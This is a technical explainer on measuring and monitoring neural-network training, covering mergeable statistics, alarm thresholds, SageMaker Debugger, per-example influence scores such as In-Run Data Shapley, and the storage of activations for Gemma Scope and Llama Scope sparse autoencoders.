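The medians from separate GPUs can't be merged into an overall median. If one GPU has the values 1, 2 and 9 and another has 5, 6 and 7, their medians are 2 and 6, and the median of all six values is 5.5. If the first GPU has 1, 2 and 3 instead, its median is still 2, but the overall median falls to 4. Each GPU's median and count are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those numbers can be right in both.

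A quantile sketch solves this approximately by keeping only some of the data. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the data lies, so the median is the 50% quantile. Suppose a GPU has room for eight values and has collected 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12 and 15. The program sorts them and keeps every second one, starting at random with the first or the second, which leaves either 1, 4, 8 and 12 or 3, 6, 9 and 15. Each remaining value now counts as two, and there is room for four more. To merge two sketches, the program pools the values that have the same count and thins them again in the same way when it runs out of room.

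Each thinning introduces a small error. In the example, three of the original values are 4 or less, but the estimate from the thinned copy is four or two, depending on the random choice. Errors from many random choices partly cancel out, so a sketch with a few thousand values can describe a very large data set well.

Merging sketches doesn't make them more accurate. In an example from *Storyboard* (2020), each sketch summarizes five minutes of response times with an error of 12%. Merging 12 of them to cover an hour leaves the error at 12%, whereas a single larger sketch of the hour would be more accurate. An engineer therefore has to choose the sketch size before the run starts.

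Extreme values need separate treatment. If the sketch's rank error is 1% of the data, it can't reliably distinguish the 99.5% quantile from the maximum. The maximum is easy to track exactly, because the larger of two maxima is the maximum of the combined data.

### What a covariance matrix can answer

The variance of each coordinate doesn't show which coordinates rise and fall together. A covariance matrix does, because it has an entry for every pair of coordinates: the average product of their distances from their means. For a residual stream of width 4,096 at 4 bytes a number, the matrix takes

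4,096 × 4,096 × 4 bytes = 67,108,864 bytes,

or 64 MiB, however many tokens go into it. The matrices for all 32 layers of the small Llama model take up 2 GiB. Storing the vectors themselves would take 123 petabytes for one layer.

Covariance matrices merge by nearly the same formula as variances. The difference between the means, d, is now a vector, and in place of its square the formula has ddᵀ, a matrix with the product of every pair of its entries:

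S = S₁ + S₂ + ddᵀ·n₁n₂/n

Dividing S by n gives the covariance matrix. Updating S takes about 34 million operations per token at each layer, or 1.1 billion for 32 layers. Training the small Llama model takes about 48 billion operations per token, so these updates would add around 2% more computation. Sampling one token in ten would reduce this to 0.2%.

A 32-bit number holds only about seven digits, so over a long run the sum eventually becomes too large for adding one more token to change it. A program can avoid this by adding up small blocks first and keeping the running total in 64 bits, which doubles its size. The model also changes as it trains, so a single matrix for the whole run would mix activations from very different sets of weights. Saving the matrices and restarting them from zero 1,000 times during the run would instead keep these periods separate, and would take about 2 terabytes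 of storage. An analyst could later merge neighbouring periods but couldn't divide a period into shorter ones.

The covariance matrix C is enough to find the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The variance along any direction v of length one is vᵀCv, so an analyst can later compute it for a direction that nobody had thought of during the run.

With a few more sums, the same matrix is enough to fit a probe. Suppose each token has a label y, such as 1 if it is part of computer code and 0 if it isn't. A least-squares probe predicts y as w·x + b, where x is the activation, and chooses w and b to make the total squared error as small as possible. The solution is

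w = C⁻¹c and b = ȳ − w·x̄

where x̄ and ȳ are the means, and c holds the covariance of each coordinate with the label. (If some coordinates duplicate others, C has no inverse, and the usual remedy is to add a small number to its diagonal.) Computing c requires the sum of y·x over all tokens, which is another 4,096 numbers, or 16 KB per property. The labels have to exist when the tokens pass through the model. If someone thinks of a new property after the run, C is available but c isn't, and fitting the probe requires regenerating activations.

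A second set of sums, from tokens not used for fitting, gives the probe's squared error on new data. It doesn't give the share of tokens that the probe classifies correctly, because that depends on each token's individual score.

A covariance matrix also hides rare events. A token with an activation 1,000 times the usual size adds as much to the variance as a million ordinary tokens, but over a trillion tokens that is an increase of only one part in a million. The matrix also contains no information about token order, since shuffling the tokens after their activations have been computed leaves it unchanged. Many nonlinear patterns are lost too. Points in a ring can have the same covariance matrix as points in a round cloud, so an analyst with only the matrix couldn't distinguish the two.

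### Amazon SageMaker Debugger

Amazon built a commercial product that combined data collection with automatic alarms. Rauschmayr, Kumar and colleagues presented it in *Amazon SageMaker Debugger* at the MLSys conference in 2021. SageMaker is Amazon's cloud service for training and running models.

Debugger collects data through hooks, which are pieces of code attached to points in the model. Each hook reads or copies the tensor (an array of numbers) passing through its point. The user chooses which tensors to save, such as weights, gradients or the outputs of certain layers, and how often, for example every 500 steps. Debugger can save them in full or reduce them to aggregates first. It uploads the files to Amazon's storage service while training continues, and separate machines read them and apply rules. When a rule finds a problem, it can raise an alarm that stops the job.

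Some of the built-in rules are simple tests on a few statistics:

| Rule | Test | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | The most common label is far more frequent than the rarest | The model learns little about rare classes |
| Poor initialisation | At the start, the variance of the outputs differs greatly between layers | Training may never converge |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | The minimum, maximum or mean is outside set limits | Updates are too small or too large |
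| Dying ReLU | A neuron outputs zero for every batch | The neuron has stopped learning |
| Overfitting | Training loss falls well below the loss on held-out data | The model is memorising its training data |

The ReLU function in the fourth row replaces negative numbers with zero. Customers used rules about loss and accuracy most often.

Running rules on separate machines means that users can add more of them without taking computing power from the training job. But the rules can examine only what the hooks have saved, and saving takes time. Rauschmayr and colleagues measured how much longer training took when Debugger saved data every 10 steps:

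| Network | All tensors | Weights only |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, one GPU | 1.9 times as long | 1.1 times |
| ResNet50, four GPUs | 2.5 times as long | 1.6 times |
| BERT large, one GPU | not measured | under 1.5 times |

BERT is an early language model, and the other two are image networks. The 1.9 for ResNet18 means that each save took about as long as nine training steps. Saving every 200 steps should then add less than 5% to training time, which fits the reported slowdown of under 1.2 times for both image networks at intervals above 200 steps. At such intervals, a fault can appear and disappear between saves. The tests saved whole tensors, so they don't show how little saving the aggregates would have slowed training.

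The rules have caught problems in practice. One customer was training an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and then reconstructs them. The loss had settled, but the reconstructed images were still blurry. Gradients and activations collected by Debugger showed that the gradients were vanishing and that most neurons in the narrowest layer were inactive. The customer redesigned the network, which reduced the model's disk space by 45% and its GPU operations by 33%. In the researchers' own test on a traffic-sign classifier, a rule detected that the loss had stopped falling. Stopping training at that point would have saved more than half of the computing time.

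Amazon closed Debugger to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to *Debugger tutorials* from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division. Existing customers can still use it, but Amazon plans no new features. In *Debugger availability change*, AWS recommends replacing Debugger with a combination of TensorBoard for histograms of gradients, activations and weights, MLflow for comparing runs, and CloudWatch for alarms on any logged measurement.

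### Monitoring large language models

On 3 December 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced an agreement to buy Neptune, whose tools record and display measurements from training runs. The two companies had already worked on tools for comparing thousands of runs, analysing measurements across layers and finding problems. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Polish Startup Neptune to Improve AI Modeling* (2025) reports that OpenAI had used Neptune's software for more than a year and planned to phase out access for others. TechInformed describes a system that logs thousands of layer-level measurements, partly to help researchers debug unstable runs.

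OpenAI's announcement doesn't list the measurements or describe any faults detected using them. Storing the measurements is unlikely to be a problem. Recording 10,000 numbers at each of a million steps takes 40 GB at 4 bytes per number, which is less than the weights of many individual models.

One useful measurement for each layer is the norm of its gradient, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries and gives the gradient's size as a single number. If each GPU holds a different part of the layer, each can sum its own squares, and the norm is the square root of the combined total. If several GPUs hold copies of the same weights and process different texts, they have to average their gradients before computing the norm, because gradients of 3 and −3 each have a norm of 3 but average to zero.

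A loss-spike alarm compares the latest loss with its recent average. If the loss has averaged about 2.00 with a standard deviation of 0.01, an alarm set six standard deviations above the average goes off at 2.06. A lower limit catches smaller spikes but causes more false alarms. With normally distributed noise, a limit of three standard deviations would cause about 1,350 false alarms in a million steps. If the same limit were applied to 1,000 layer statistics, it would cause more than one false alarm per step on average. A limit of six standard deviations would reduce that to about one in the million steps, but real training statistics have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so an engineer has to set the limits from experience.

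The cause of a loss spike may occur many steps before it. The training job can keep the latest batches and layer statistics in memory and write them to disk only when an alarm goes off. An engineer can then see which layer's statistics changed first and decide whether to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

The largest activation in a layer is another simple statistic. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) show how much it can vary in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*. They measured it mainly because it matters for quantization, which stores numbers in fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run. An 8-bit scheme might have 127 steps on each side of zero. If the largest activation is 127, each step can be 1, but if it is 12,700, each step has to be 100 and most ordinary activations round to zero.

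The researchers ran 27 versions of publicly available models on about 19.5 million tokens of text. Hooks at six types of location, including the residual stream and the attention output, recorded the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and several other statistics. The researchers also kept running estimates of quantiles, so they never had to save the activations. For a model the size of the small Llama, saving the residual stream alone would have taken about 5 terabytes. The paper doesn't name the quantile algorithm or give its error.

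Each model's largest activation ranged from the hundreds to 696,320, with the highest value in a 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 model. In 22 of the 24 models in the main comparison, the maximum was in the residual stream. Larger models usually had higher maxima than smaller ones in the same family, but differences between families were much greater.

A maximum can depend on a single unusual token, so the researchers tested how stable their maxima were. For four models, they repeated the full measurement on five random sets of 1,000 texts and five of 2,000, all drawn from the original 5,000. The standard deviation of the maximum was at most 10.1% of its mean with 1,000 texts and at most 8.2% with 2,000, which is small compared with the differences between families. But the sets partly overlapped and all came from the same 5,000 texts, so the test doesn't show how much the maximum would change with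 different kinds of text. The researchers mention longer texts and rare inputs as possible exceptions.

The study measured finished or saved models rather than a model during training, but it included four versions of Ling-mini from different points in training. The maximum rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 9,024, 9,600 and then 10,240 after 20 trillion. The total increase of 34% is fairly convincing. The last increase, under 7%, is smaller than the variation in the least stable model, though all four measurements used the same texts.

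A running maximum is not enough for some checks, such as whether an activation is massive. Earlier researchers defined a massive activation as one that is above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same token's vector. One Qwen2.5 model had a maximum of 7,968, but the median for that token was 13.9, so the ratio was only about 570 and the activation did not qualify. This ratio cannot be calculated later from the overall maximum and the overall median, so a hook has to make the comparison while it has the whole vector.

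Quantiles can't replace the maximum either. In a small test of 8-bit quantization, cutting off everything above the 99.9% quantile left an error almost as large as the original signal for most of the models with medium or high maxima. The few values above the cutoff accounted for most of the signal's energy.

### Detecting changes in behaviour

These statistics have mostly detected failures to learn, but a model that learns well can still behave badly. The traffic-sign network from the Debugger study had a test accuracy of 90.6%, but it often confused left with right, such as by labelling a "keep left" sign as "keep right". None of the built-in rules detected this. Rauschmayr and colleagues found it by looking at saved images the network had misclassified, and traced it to a step that randomly rotated the training images.

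An alarm can detect a change in behaviour by measuring behaviour directly. In another experiment, the same researchers repeatedly removed filters from an image network and retrained it. Their custom rule ended the experiment when accuracy on held-out images fell too far, which happened after eight rounds. The rule was based on the network's answers, so it isn't evidence that internal statistics can reveal such a change.

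*How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* (Hu, Jain et al., 2025) uses principal components and hidden Markov models to identify distinct phases of training and to show how networks learn different parts of their data. A hidden Markov model assumes that a process moves between a few unobserved states, and estimates from a series of measurements when the process changed state. This can show that something about the network changed at a certain step, but finding out whether and how its behaviour changed still requires testing the network at that step.

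Batch averages are poor at detecting changes in behaviour that affect only a few tokens. Suppose a new behaviour shifts the activations of 1,000 tokens in a batch of 16 million by one standard deviation along some direction. The batch average then moves by about 0.00006 standard deviations. Random variation between batches is about 0.00025, four times as much, so an analyst would miss the change even if they knew which direction to watch.

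A fixed set of test prompts makes the same change much easier to see. If 1,000 prompts all bring out the behaviour, the average moves by a full standard deviation, while its random variation is only about 0.03 standard deviations. An analyst has to choose the behaviour in advance and run extra forward passes, but most of the work can wait until after training, when the prompts can be run through saved checkpoints. The test has to run during training only if its result might change the run, or if the behaviour could appear and disappear between two checkpoints.

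## Measuring the influence of training examples during the run

Statistics and alarms can show that a model changed at a certain step, but not which training texts caused the change. To clean a data set, trace an unwanted behavior to its source or pay the owners of useful text, researchers need a score for each example's influence. One way to compute this score is to compare gradients. If a training text moves the weights in a direction that also lowers the loss on a second text, it has helped the model predict the second text.

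At 2 bytes a number, the gradient from a single text takes up 16 GB for the small Llama model, as much as the weights. If the model's 15 trillion training tokens came in texts of 8,192 tokens, saving one gradient per text would take 29 exabytes, over seven times as much as the residual vectors. In ordinary training, the GPU processes a batch of texts together and produces only their summed gradient, so getting the gradients one at a time means running a separate backward pass for each text.

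*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) introduces In-Run Data Shapley, which avoids both problems. It calculates the scores from numbers that the backward pass already produces, and keeps only the scores.

### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a group's earnings among its members. Suppose training on text A alone would lower the loss by 6 units, text B alone by 4, and both together by 8, because the texts partly teach the same thing. If A comes first, it gets credit for 6 units and B for the remaining 2. If B comes first, each gets 4. Averaging over the two orders gives A 5 units and B 3, which add up to 8. With more texts, the average covers every possible order.

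Earlier researchers applied this to whole training runs, which meant training a new model for each subset of the data. Even with shortcuts, that takes far too much computation for a large model. The method also measures how useful a text is on average across many possible models, whereas a company usually wants to know about the one it has deployed.

Wang and colleagues instead divide the credit for each training step among the texts in the batch. The credit depends on how the loss on validation texts, which are not in the training data, would change if the step used only some of the batch. A training text's final score is the sum of its scores from every step that used it. A batch of 16 texts still has 65,536 subsets, so they approximate the scores.

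A single step changes the weights so little that the loss changes almost in proportion. Let g be the gradient from a training text, v the gradient from a validation text, and η the learning rate. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest update rule, the training text changes the weights by −ηg. This lowers the validation loss by about

η × (v · g)

where the dot product v · g multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. For a model with two weights, suppose v is (2, −1) and η is 0.01. A text with gradient (1, 0) scores 0.02, so it helped, while a text with gradient (0, 3) scores −0.03, so it did harm. (The paper's formula has the opposite sign because it measures the change in loss.)

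In this first-order estimate, a text's effect doesn't depend on the rest of the batch or the order in which texts are considered, so there is no shared credit to divide. The result matches the ideal form of TracIn, an earlier method from *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020). According to Wang and colleagues, that ideal form had been considered computationally infeasible, so their main advance is computing it efficiently.

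The Shapley value makes a difference in the second-order version, which also allows for the validation gradient changing as the weights move:

η × (v · g) − (η²/2) × gᵀHG

Here G is the sum of the gradients in the batch, and H, the Hessian, is a matrix showing how each entry of v changes with each weight. Suppose a model has one weight w, currently 1, and a validation loss of w²/2. A batch contains two identical texts, each with a gradient of 1, and η is 0.1. Training on one copy would lower the loss by 0.095, and training on both lowers it by 0.18. The first-order estimate credits each copy with a reduction of 0.1, which is too much. The second-order estimate credits each with 0.09, which splits the combined reduction equally between them.

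### Computing the dot product without the gradients

Most of a language model's weights are in linear layers, which multiply an input vector a by a matrix of weights. For a single token, the gradient of that matrix is the outer product of a and b, where b is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The entry in row j and column k is just a_j × b_k. If a second token has vectors a′ and b′, the dot product of the two gradients is

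Σ a_j b_k a′_j b′_k = (Σ a_j a′_j) × (Σ b_k b′_k) = (a · a′) × (b · b′)

with the first sum running over every row and column. For example, let a = (1, 2), b = (3, 1), a′ = (2, 1) and b′ = (1, −1). The first gradient has the entries 3, 1, 6 and 2, and the second has 2, −2, 1 and −1, so their dot product is 6 − 2 + 6 − 2 = 8. The short route gives 4 × 2 = 8.

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, each gradient has 16.8 million numbers. Computing the dot product of two gradients without forming them requires only two vectors of 4,096 numbers per token, about a two-thousandth as many. The backward pass already uses these vectors, so the training job only has to take their dot products before the memory is reused. Adding the results from all the layers gives the gradient dot product for the whole model.

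A text of T tokens has a gradient that is the sum of T outer products. The dot product of two texts therefore includes every pairing of a token from one with a token from the other:

Σ (a_s · a′_t) × (b_s · b′_t)

For texts of T tokens, the software computes a T × T table of input products and another of output-gradient products, multiplies them entry by entry, and adds up the results. In an earlier version of the paper, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) note that this saves memory only when 2T² is less than the number of weights in the layer. At width 4,096, the limit is about 2,900 tokens. For longer texts, it takes less memory to form the layer's two gradients and compute their dot product directly. The study's texts are already too long for some layers of its main model, GPT-2 Small. They have 1,024 tokens, so the two tables hold 2.1 million numbers, while the model's smallest attention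 matrices have only 0.6 million weights.

The job runs the validation texts through the model together with the training batch, so one backward pass produces all the vectors. It then builds the weight update from the training texts' vectors alone, so the model does not learn from the validation texts. The second-order version needs one more backward pass but does not need to store the Hessian.

### Speed and findings

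Wang and colleagues measured the training speed of GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights, on one GPU:

| Method | Texts per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.2 |
| First-order scores | 70.5 |
| Second-order scores | 34.4 |
| First-order scores, separate gradients | 4.2 |
| Second-order scores, separate gradients | 1.8 |

Computing first-order scores slowed training by 7%, and computing second-order scores roughly halved its speed. The paper reports a speedup of more than 30 times over computing separate gradients, but the table shows 17 and 19 times. The slowdown depends on the number of validation texts, since each has to pass through the model at every scored step. Adding one validation text to a batch of 16 increases the computation by about 6%, and adding 16 would double it.

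Influence scores need little storage. The earlier version describes 500,000 steps with 16 texts each, or 8 million texts. Storing one 4-byte score per text takes 32 MB, while storing their full gradients would take about 4 petabytes.

The researchers checked the first-order scores at one point in training against estimates averaged over 1,000 random orders of the batch, and found a typical error of about 0.0003. In the earlier version, with outliers removed, the first-order method usually predicted the loss changes for parts of a batch to within 10% of the real ones, and the second-order method to within 4%. These tests show that the approximation works for a single SGD step, but not how well the scores describe a whole run.

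The researchers trained GPT-2 on about 10 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text that its creators had already filtered, and found that 16% of the texts had negative second-order scores. Their most practical finding was that a new model trained without those texts took about 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss. Some of the removed texts were clearly of low quality, but others may only have been unlike the validation texts. The reduction in steps also applies only to the second run, so it doesn't make up for the compute used in the first unless someone reuses the cleaned data. The researchers ran further tests on Pythia-410M, a model about three times as large as GPT-2.

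In another experiment, Wang and colleagues tracked the scores over the first 10,000 steps, using a mathematical text for validation. Papers from arXiv, a site for scientific preprints, contributed far more than their share of the data would predict. General web pages helped in the first few steps, then did slight harm, and finally had almost no effect. They suggest that such pages teach basic grammar and common knowledge, which the model needs mainly at the start. A score computed only from the finished model would not show this change.

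The researchers also tested whether the scores could find a training text from a rewritten version of it. They compared them with influence functions, which use the finished model to estimate the effect of removing an example, and BM25, which measures word overlap. The table gives the original's average rank among about 320,000 texts:

| Validation text | First-order scores | Influence function | BM25 |
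|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the original | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32 | 39 | 2 |
| New text on a similar topic | 146 | 292 | 20,917 |

Wang and colleagues use the last row to argue that the owners of training data deserve some payment even when a model's output doesn't resemble their text. The ranks support this only weakly, because they are averages over just three groups of texts and a high rank doesn't show that the model would have written anything different without the original. Word overlap, measured with BM25, was also better at some tasks. Among the 1,000 texts that each method ranked highest for a set of legal documents, legal texts appeared at 73 times the rate expected by chance with BM25 and 15 times with the first-order scores.

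### Gradient norms and batch size

The dot product of a gradient with itself is its squared norm. For one token in a linear layer, this is (a · a) × (b · b), so the same trick gives the size of each text's gradient without forming it. Researchers had developed this calculation for differential privacy, and Wang and colleagues adapted their method from it. Training with differential privacy limits how much any one example can change the model, which requires computing the size of each example's gradient.

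The norms can also help engineers choose a batch size through the gradient noise scale, which is the total variance of the individual gradients divided by the squared norm of their true average. If the noise scale is 49, the random part of the average gradient in a batch of 49 texts is about as large as the useful part. A much smaller batch gives a mostly random update, while adding texts to a much larger one improves the update very little.

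Two measurements are enough to estimate the noise scale, N/S, where N is the variance of the individual gradients and S is the squared norm of the true average gradient. The squared norm averages S + N for individual gradients and S + N/100 for gradients of batches of 100. If these measurements are 50 and 1.49, then N is 49, S is 1 and the noise scale is 49. The squared norms add up across GPUs, so they are a mergeable summary.

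*Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (Gray, Tiwari and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this with even less computation. A normalisation layer rescales each vector and has only a few weights per coordinate, so at width 4,096 a text's gradient there has thousands of numbers instead of millions. The noise scale of these layers alone predicted the whole transformer's well, and measuring it did not slow training. The researchers used it to adjust the batch size during a run, which cut training time by 18%. *OpenGNS* (2026) is an open dataset of noise scales for language, vision and image-generating diffusion models.

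### Saving checkpoints or projected gradients

In-run scores measure influence only on the validation texts chosen beforehand. An analyst who has saved checkpoints and the training texts can choose a new validation text years later. Garima and colleagues made TracIn practical by computing the dot products only at saved checkpoints and only for selected layers. But computing gradients for every training text at one checkpoint takes about as much computation as training on all of them once, so using ten checkpoints takes about as much as ten training runs. According to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024), researchers often use only the last checkpoint for this reason.

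The checkpoint version also assumes that training used each example once between consecutive checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. The checkpoint version also ignores when the model saw each text, but this can be an advantage. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains that the ideal version almost certainly gives two identical examples different scores because the model saw them at different steps, while the checkpoint version gives them the same score. The ideal version is therefore better for explaining what happened in one run, and the checkpoint version is better for estimating the usual effect of such an example.

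A third option is to shrink each gradient with a random projection before saving it. The projection replaces the gradient with a few thousand random combinations of its entries, and dot products between the shortened vectors are close to those between the full gradients. With 4,096 combinations, the typical error is about 1/64 of the product of the two gradients' norms, so strong influences are still detectable but weak ones can't be distinguished from the error.

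TRAK combines random projection with a linear approximation of the model's output. Wang and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it usually needs several trained models to work well, and the largest experiment in its original paper was fine-tuning BERT-base. LoGra, the projection method in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024), extends influence functions to models with billions of weights. LoGra uses the outer-product structure by shrinking the input and output-gradient vectors before multiplying them. Shrinking each vector to 64 numbers leaves 4,096 numbers per layer instead of 16.8 million.

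The table compares these options for the small Llama model, assuming texts of 8,192 tokens and 224 weight matrices with 4,096 projected numbers each.

| Saved data | Size | Work needed to score a new validation text |
|---|---|---|
| In-run scores | 7 GB per validation set | Repeat the training run |
| Ten checkpoints and the training tokens | 160 GB plus 60 TB | Compute all training gradients at each checkpoint |
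| Projected gradients | 3.4 petabytes | Compute the new text's gradient and compare it with the saved ones |
| Full gradients | 29 exabytes | The same |

The last two rows are simple only if all the gradients come from the finished model. If the job saved gradients during training, the analyst also needs the weights from each step to compute the new text's gradient at those weights.

### Limits of the scores

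*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) describes In-Run Data Shapley's need for validation data in advance as a key limitation. The same objection applies to simulations, where researchers must also choose beforehand what to look for, and it matters most for unexpected faults. If users discover after release that a model gives dangerous advice about a certain drug, developers can't use the scores to find which texts taught it to unless the validation set included a similar question. Wang and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints for such cases, but say it is unclear which ones to choose.

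The scores also count only the immediate effect of each step. A text that teaches the model basic algebra may make thousands of later texts more useful, but its score includes none of what the model learns from those later texts. A high score therefore doesn't mean that removing the text would have made the finished model much worse, and finding that out still requires retraining.

The scores also depend on the update rule. Large language models usually train with Adam or a close variant, which divides the recent average of each weight's gradient by the gradient's typical size. Suppose a text has the gradient (10, 0.1), and these are also the typical gradient sizes for the two weights. SGD moves the first weight 100 times as far as the second, but Adam moves both equally. If the validation gradient is (1, −2), the SGD formula gives 10 − 0.2 = 9.8, so the text seems helpful. With the Adam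 update, the score is 1 − 2 = −1, so the text actually did harm. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 with AdamW, a variant of Adam, but computed the scores as if they had used SGD.

*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports three correlations between SGD-based scores and true contributions under Adam: 0.11 in the abstract, 0.74 in the introduction and 0.84 in a test within a single run. The single-run test is the most direct, and it suggests that SGD-based scores are a rough guide to contributions under Adam. The researchers also retrained models on many subsets of the data and found a correlation of only 0.06 between the values of the same texts under SGD and under Adam. Some of that disagreement may be noise, because values from retraining can vary widely even when the optimizer stays the same.

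The version proposed for Adam replaces the optimizer's division with a linear approximation based on the previous step, so it still needs only one backward pass. The exact Adam formula correlated above 0.99 with the measured effect of single Adam steps, and the approximation correlated at 0.98 with the exact formula. On GPT-2 Small, training ran at 95% of its normal speed and used almost no extra memory.

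Evidence that the new scores are more useful comes from small models. Ding and colleagues trained DistilBERT on 5,000 film-review sentences, then retrained it without some of them. Removing the lowest-scoring 10% gave 88.8% accuracy, compared with 87.0% for a random 10%. When they removed 20%, the gap was only 0.35 percentage points, or about three of the 872 test sentences.

They also repeated the search for rewritten texts, using a model with 82 million weights. When the validation text contained part of the original, the Adam version ranked the original third or fourth on average out of about 1,000 texts, while the SGD version ranked it 166th. In a similar test, Wang and colleagues' SGD scores had ranked the original first out of 320,000. The two tests used different models, data and lengths of training, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

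Both groups measured speed on a single GPU, and their largest model has about a twentieth as many weights as the small Llama model. In a run with many copies of the model, each copy needs the validation texts' vectors to score its part of the batch. It can process the validation texts itself, which repeats the work on every copy, or receive the vectors over a network that is already busy with gradients. Scoring only one step in ten would cut the extra work by nine tenths. The results would still show which kinds of text helped, but if the model saw each text only once, nine texts in ten would have no score.

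## Storing or regenerating activations: Gemma Scope and Llama Scope

Influence scores depend on weights that exist for only one step of a training run. A finished model's weights no longer change, so an analyst can either store its activations or regenerate them.

Gemma Scope, from Google DeepMind, and Llama Scope, led by researchers at Fudan University, are 2024 projects that each trained hundreds of sparse autoencoders on open language models. In most of this work, the largest models had eight or nine billion weights. Gemma Scope stored all its activations on disk, while Llama Scope stored none.

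### Training a sparse autoencoder

A single coordinate of an activation rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise. Researchers train sparse autoencoders hoping that each learned direction, or feature, will have a clear meaning. He et al. found a feature in one Llama Scope autoencoder that was active only in text about Brexit. In an autoencoder with a quarter as many features, the closest match covered historical movements in general.

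Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write the two halves of the network as

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list f, with one number for each feature. The function σ then sets most of these numbers to zero. In Gemma Scope, each feature has a learned threshold, and σ sets any value below it to zero. Llama Scope keeps only the 50 largest values during training. The decoder multiplies each remaining value by its feature's direction, which is a column of W_dec, and adds up the results to get x̂, an approximate copy of x.

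The Gemma Scope loss has one term for the error of the copy and one for the number of features used:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero values in f)

Suppose activations have two coordinates, λ is 0.5, and the autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features together can copy the activation (3, 4.5) exactly, for a loss of 2 × 0.5 = 1. The third feature alone, at a strength of 5.4, gives (3.24, 4.32), with a squared error of 0.09 and a loss of 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.59, so training favours the single feature. If λ were below 0.09, training would favour the exact copy.

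Nobody knows the best λ in advance, so researchers usually train several autoencoders on the same activations, each with a different λ. They may also want to vary the width, which is the number of features. Gemma Scope's widths ranged from about 16,000 to a million.

An autoencoder uses up its training data quickly because it is only two layers deep and each input is a whole vector, whereas a language model's input is a token number. Lieberum and colleagues trained on batches of 4,096 activations. With eight TPU v3 chips, Google's AI processors, they could process a batch in 45 milliseconds for an autoencoder with 131,000 features, or 91,000 activations a second. The 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 model has a width of 3,584, so at 4 bytes a number the chips need 1.3 GB of data every second. In comparison, a GPU training the small Llama model reads about 33 KB of token numbers a second.

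An equal share of the bandwidth of the storage system behind the Llama 3 runs would have given eight processors just under 1 GB a second, too slow for even this one autoencoder. Narrower autoencoders need less arithmetic per activation, so they can use data even faster. Lieberum and colleagues found that, for the smallest ones, copying data from the host computer to the chips took longer than the training step itself.

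### Gemma Scope's 20 pebibytes

Gemma Scope covers three sites in every layer of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights: the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream. Most of its autoencoders trained on 8 billion tokens. For one site in one layer of the larger model, the activations take

8 × 10⁹ tokens × 3,584 numbers × 4 bytes = 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes,

which is 115 TB, or about 100 TiB. (A tebibyte, TiB, is 1.1 TB, and a pebibyte, PiB, is 1,024 TiB.) The larger model has 42 layers and therefore 126 such sets, for nearly 13 PiB. The smaller model has 26 layers and a width of 2,304, and its 78 sets add another 5 PiB. The sum is close to the 17 PiB that Lieberum and colleagues report for the two models.

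The project's activations totaled about 20 PiB, or 22.5 petabytes. The rest came from autoencoders trained on 16 billion tokens, a few layers of a 27-billion-weight model, and a reserve of spare tokens. The total is nearly a tenth of the capacity of the Llama 3 storage system, even though the activations came from a tiny fraction of the text that a language model trains on.

Reading speed was a problem as well as disk space, because each autoencoder needed more than 1 GiB a second and the researchers wanted to train many at once. They put a group of data servers between the disks and the training jobs. Each server handled one continuous slice of the activations from a given site and layer, and held some batches from it in memory. All the training jobs for that site requested batches from the same servers, so ten autoencoders could share one read from disk. As jobs requested more, the servers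 loaded new batches and discarded the oldest.

Jobs ran at different speeds because some autoencoders were wider than others and some jobs crashed or temporarily lost their machines. Each job therefore kept a list of the batches it had processed, so that the servers could go through the data again and supply any that a slow job had missed. As a result, two autoencoders might train on somewhat different data in a different order, which makes comparisons between them slightly less clean. Lieberum and colleagues considered the gain in efficiency well worth this drawback.

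The next release was about five times as large. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), puts the stored data at about 110 petabytes, nearly half the capacity of the Llama 3 system. The project covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion weights. It also includes networks that read several layers at once, such as one that trains on four layers and so needs four vectors for every token. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the amount of input to these networks grows in proportion to the number of layers, while the number of weights grows with the square of that number.

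### Why activations need shuffling

Activations from the same document tend to be similar. If a training job read 1,024-token documents in order, a batch of 4,096 activations would cover only four documents. If one were a recipe, cooking features would be active in a quarter of the batch and then perhaps not again for hundreds of batches, so the weight updates would shift with the topic. Shuffling the activations first gives each batch a mix from many documents.

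Shuffling is simple when the data fit in memory, but difficult when they don't. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes a 100 TB data set of 100 billion activations, each 1 KB. At first, Anthropic's engineers divided the shuffled order between many jobs. Each job read the entire data set and wrote out only its own share. If each job could hold 100 GB in memory, this would take 1,000 jobs, which would read 100 PB in total. As the data grew, the time needed to shuffle them rose from hours to days.

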